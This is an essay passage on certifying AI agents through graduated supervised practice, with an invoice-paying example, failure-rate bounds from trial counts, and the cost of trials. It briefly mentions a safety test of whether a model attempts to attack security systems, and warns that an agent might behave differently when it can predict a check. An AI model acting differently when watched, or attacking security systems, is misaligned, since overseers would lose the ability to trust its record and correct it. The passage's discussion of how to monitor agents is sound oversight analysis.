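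On November 30, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable AI systems may become until developers show that their safeguards are sufficient. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One proposed measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. It could work for a warning threshold because it only has to change as models become more capable and need not resemble any job. Developers would still need separate evidence that the monitoring works.

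### Examination followed by supervised practice

Professions usually treat an examination as permission to begin work under supervision. In the United Kingdom, medical graduates get provisional registration and work under senior doctors for a year before they can register fully. Many then train for several more years in a specialty. Learner pilots pass written tests but train with an instructor, and they fly alone only when the instructor allows it.

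In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors extend trust one activity at a time. At first a trainee only watches, then acts with a supervisor in the room, then with one on call, and eventually alone. A trainee could be ready to stitch wounds alone but still need a supervisor in the room when inserting a breathing tube. Each decision to extend trust is close to certification as defined here, because it concerns a particular person and a particular task.

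An owner could treat an agent in much the same way. Suppose a firm wants an agent to pay its invoices. It first defines failure, which might include paying the wrong amount, paying without authority, or not asking about a suspicious bill. It also decides what failure rate it can accept. At first the agent only proposes payments and a bookkeeper makes them. Once the agent has a good enough record, it may pay small invoices alone, and later larger ones. Google DeepMind's framework for cognitive tests also recommends trials on the actual workflow before deployment.

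The length of the record determines how much the firm can conclude from it. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the firm can claim only that the failure rate is below 1%. It can then set a spending limit based on that rate. The table applies if a failed payment loses the whole amount and the firm will accept an average loss of up to $5 per invoice.

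| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Largest payment the agent may make alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | $100 |
| 300 | 1% | $500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $5,000 |

With one failure in 300 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the firm would need about 473 trials in total, with no further failures, to get it back below 1%.

The same rule applies to a developer's safety tests. If Astra made no attempt to attack the security systems in 100 tests, that would support only the claim that it attempts such attacks less than 3% of the time, and only in situations like those tested.

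The trials must also be a fair sample of the work. Three hundred invoices from one supplier, in the same layout, are close to a single trial repeated 300 times. Large invoices may have more complicated terms and attract more fraud, so a clean record with $100 payments is only partial evidence that the agent can handle $5,000 ones. Each time the limit rises, the bookkeeper should go back to approving the agent's payments for a while. The firm should also keep checking some payments at random after it stops approving every one, because an agent might behave differently when it can predict a check.

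It is much harder to collect enough trials of extended tasks. If the job is to close a company's accounts each month, one company provides only 12 trials a year, so collecting 300 would take 25 years. An accounting firm with 100 similar clients could collect 300 in three months.

### Whether a trial can keep up with the models

Developers and buyers reasonably object that such trials are slow and expensive, and that the next model makes them obsolete. Professionals in OpenAI's GDPval study needed 109 minutes per check. At that rate, checking 300 pieces of work would take 545 hours, or about 14 weeks for one person working full time, and by then the vendor may well have released a better model. Benchmark results are available on the day of release, and on this view they are the only evidence that arrives in time. OpenAI similarly wrote in its 2025 framework that more frequent releases require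 evaluations that can keep pace, with deeper checks from time to time.

The objection is strongest when the buyer has to choose which of several new agents to try. No trial can cover all of them, and the buyer can use benchmark scores to narrow the list with little effort.

This argument is weaker against supervised practice, because the agent does useful work during the trial. According to the GDPval figures, even a model that fails most tasks can save time when a professional checks all its work. So a firm can start using an agent on the day of release, with low limits and a person approving each step. These checks protect the firm and also produce a record of how the agent performs.

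A firm that has kept its 300 invoices and the correct results can run a new model on them within days, much as OpenAI used its 54,000 coding tasks to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm can't learn from old cases how suppliers would have replied to the new model's emails, so the new model would still need some supervised work, but perhaps less than the first one did. If the new model isn't better by enough to justify another trial, the firm can keep the old one for as long as the vendor supports it.

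For some jobs, no affordable trial will be long enough to show that an agent is reliable enough. If a single mistake could kill someone, a failure rate below 0.1% may still be too high, and showing that the rate is even that low takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. While the agent's reliability is unproven, a hospital could let it prepare prescriptions and have a pharmacist approve each one.
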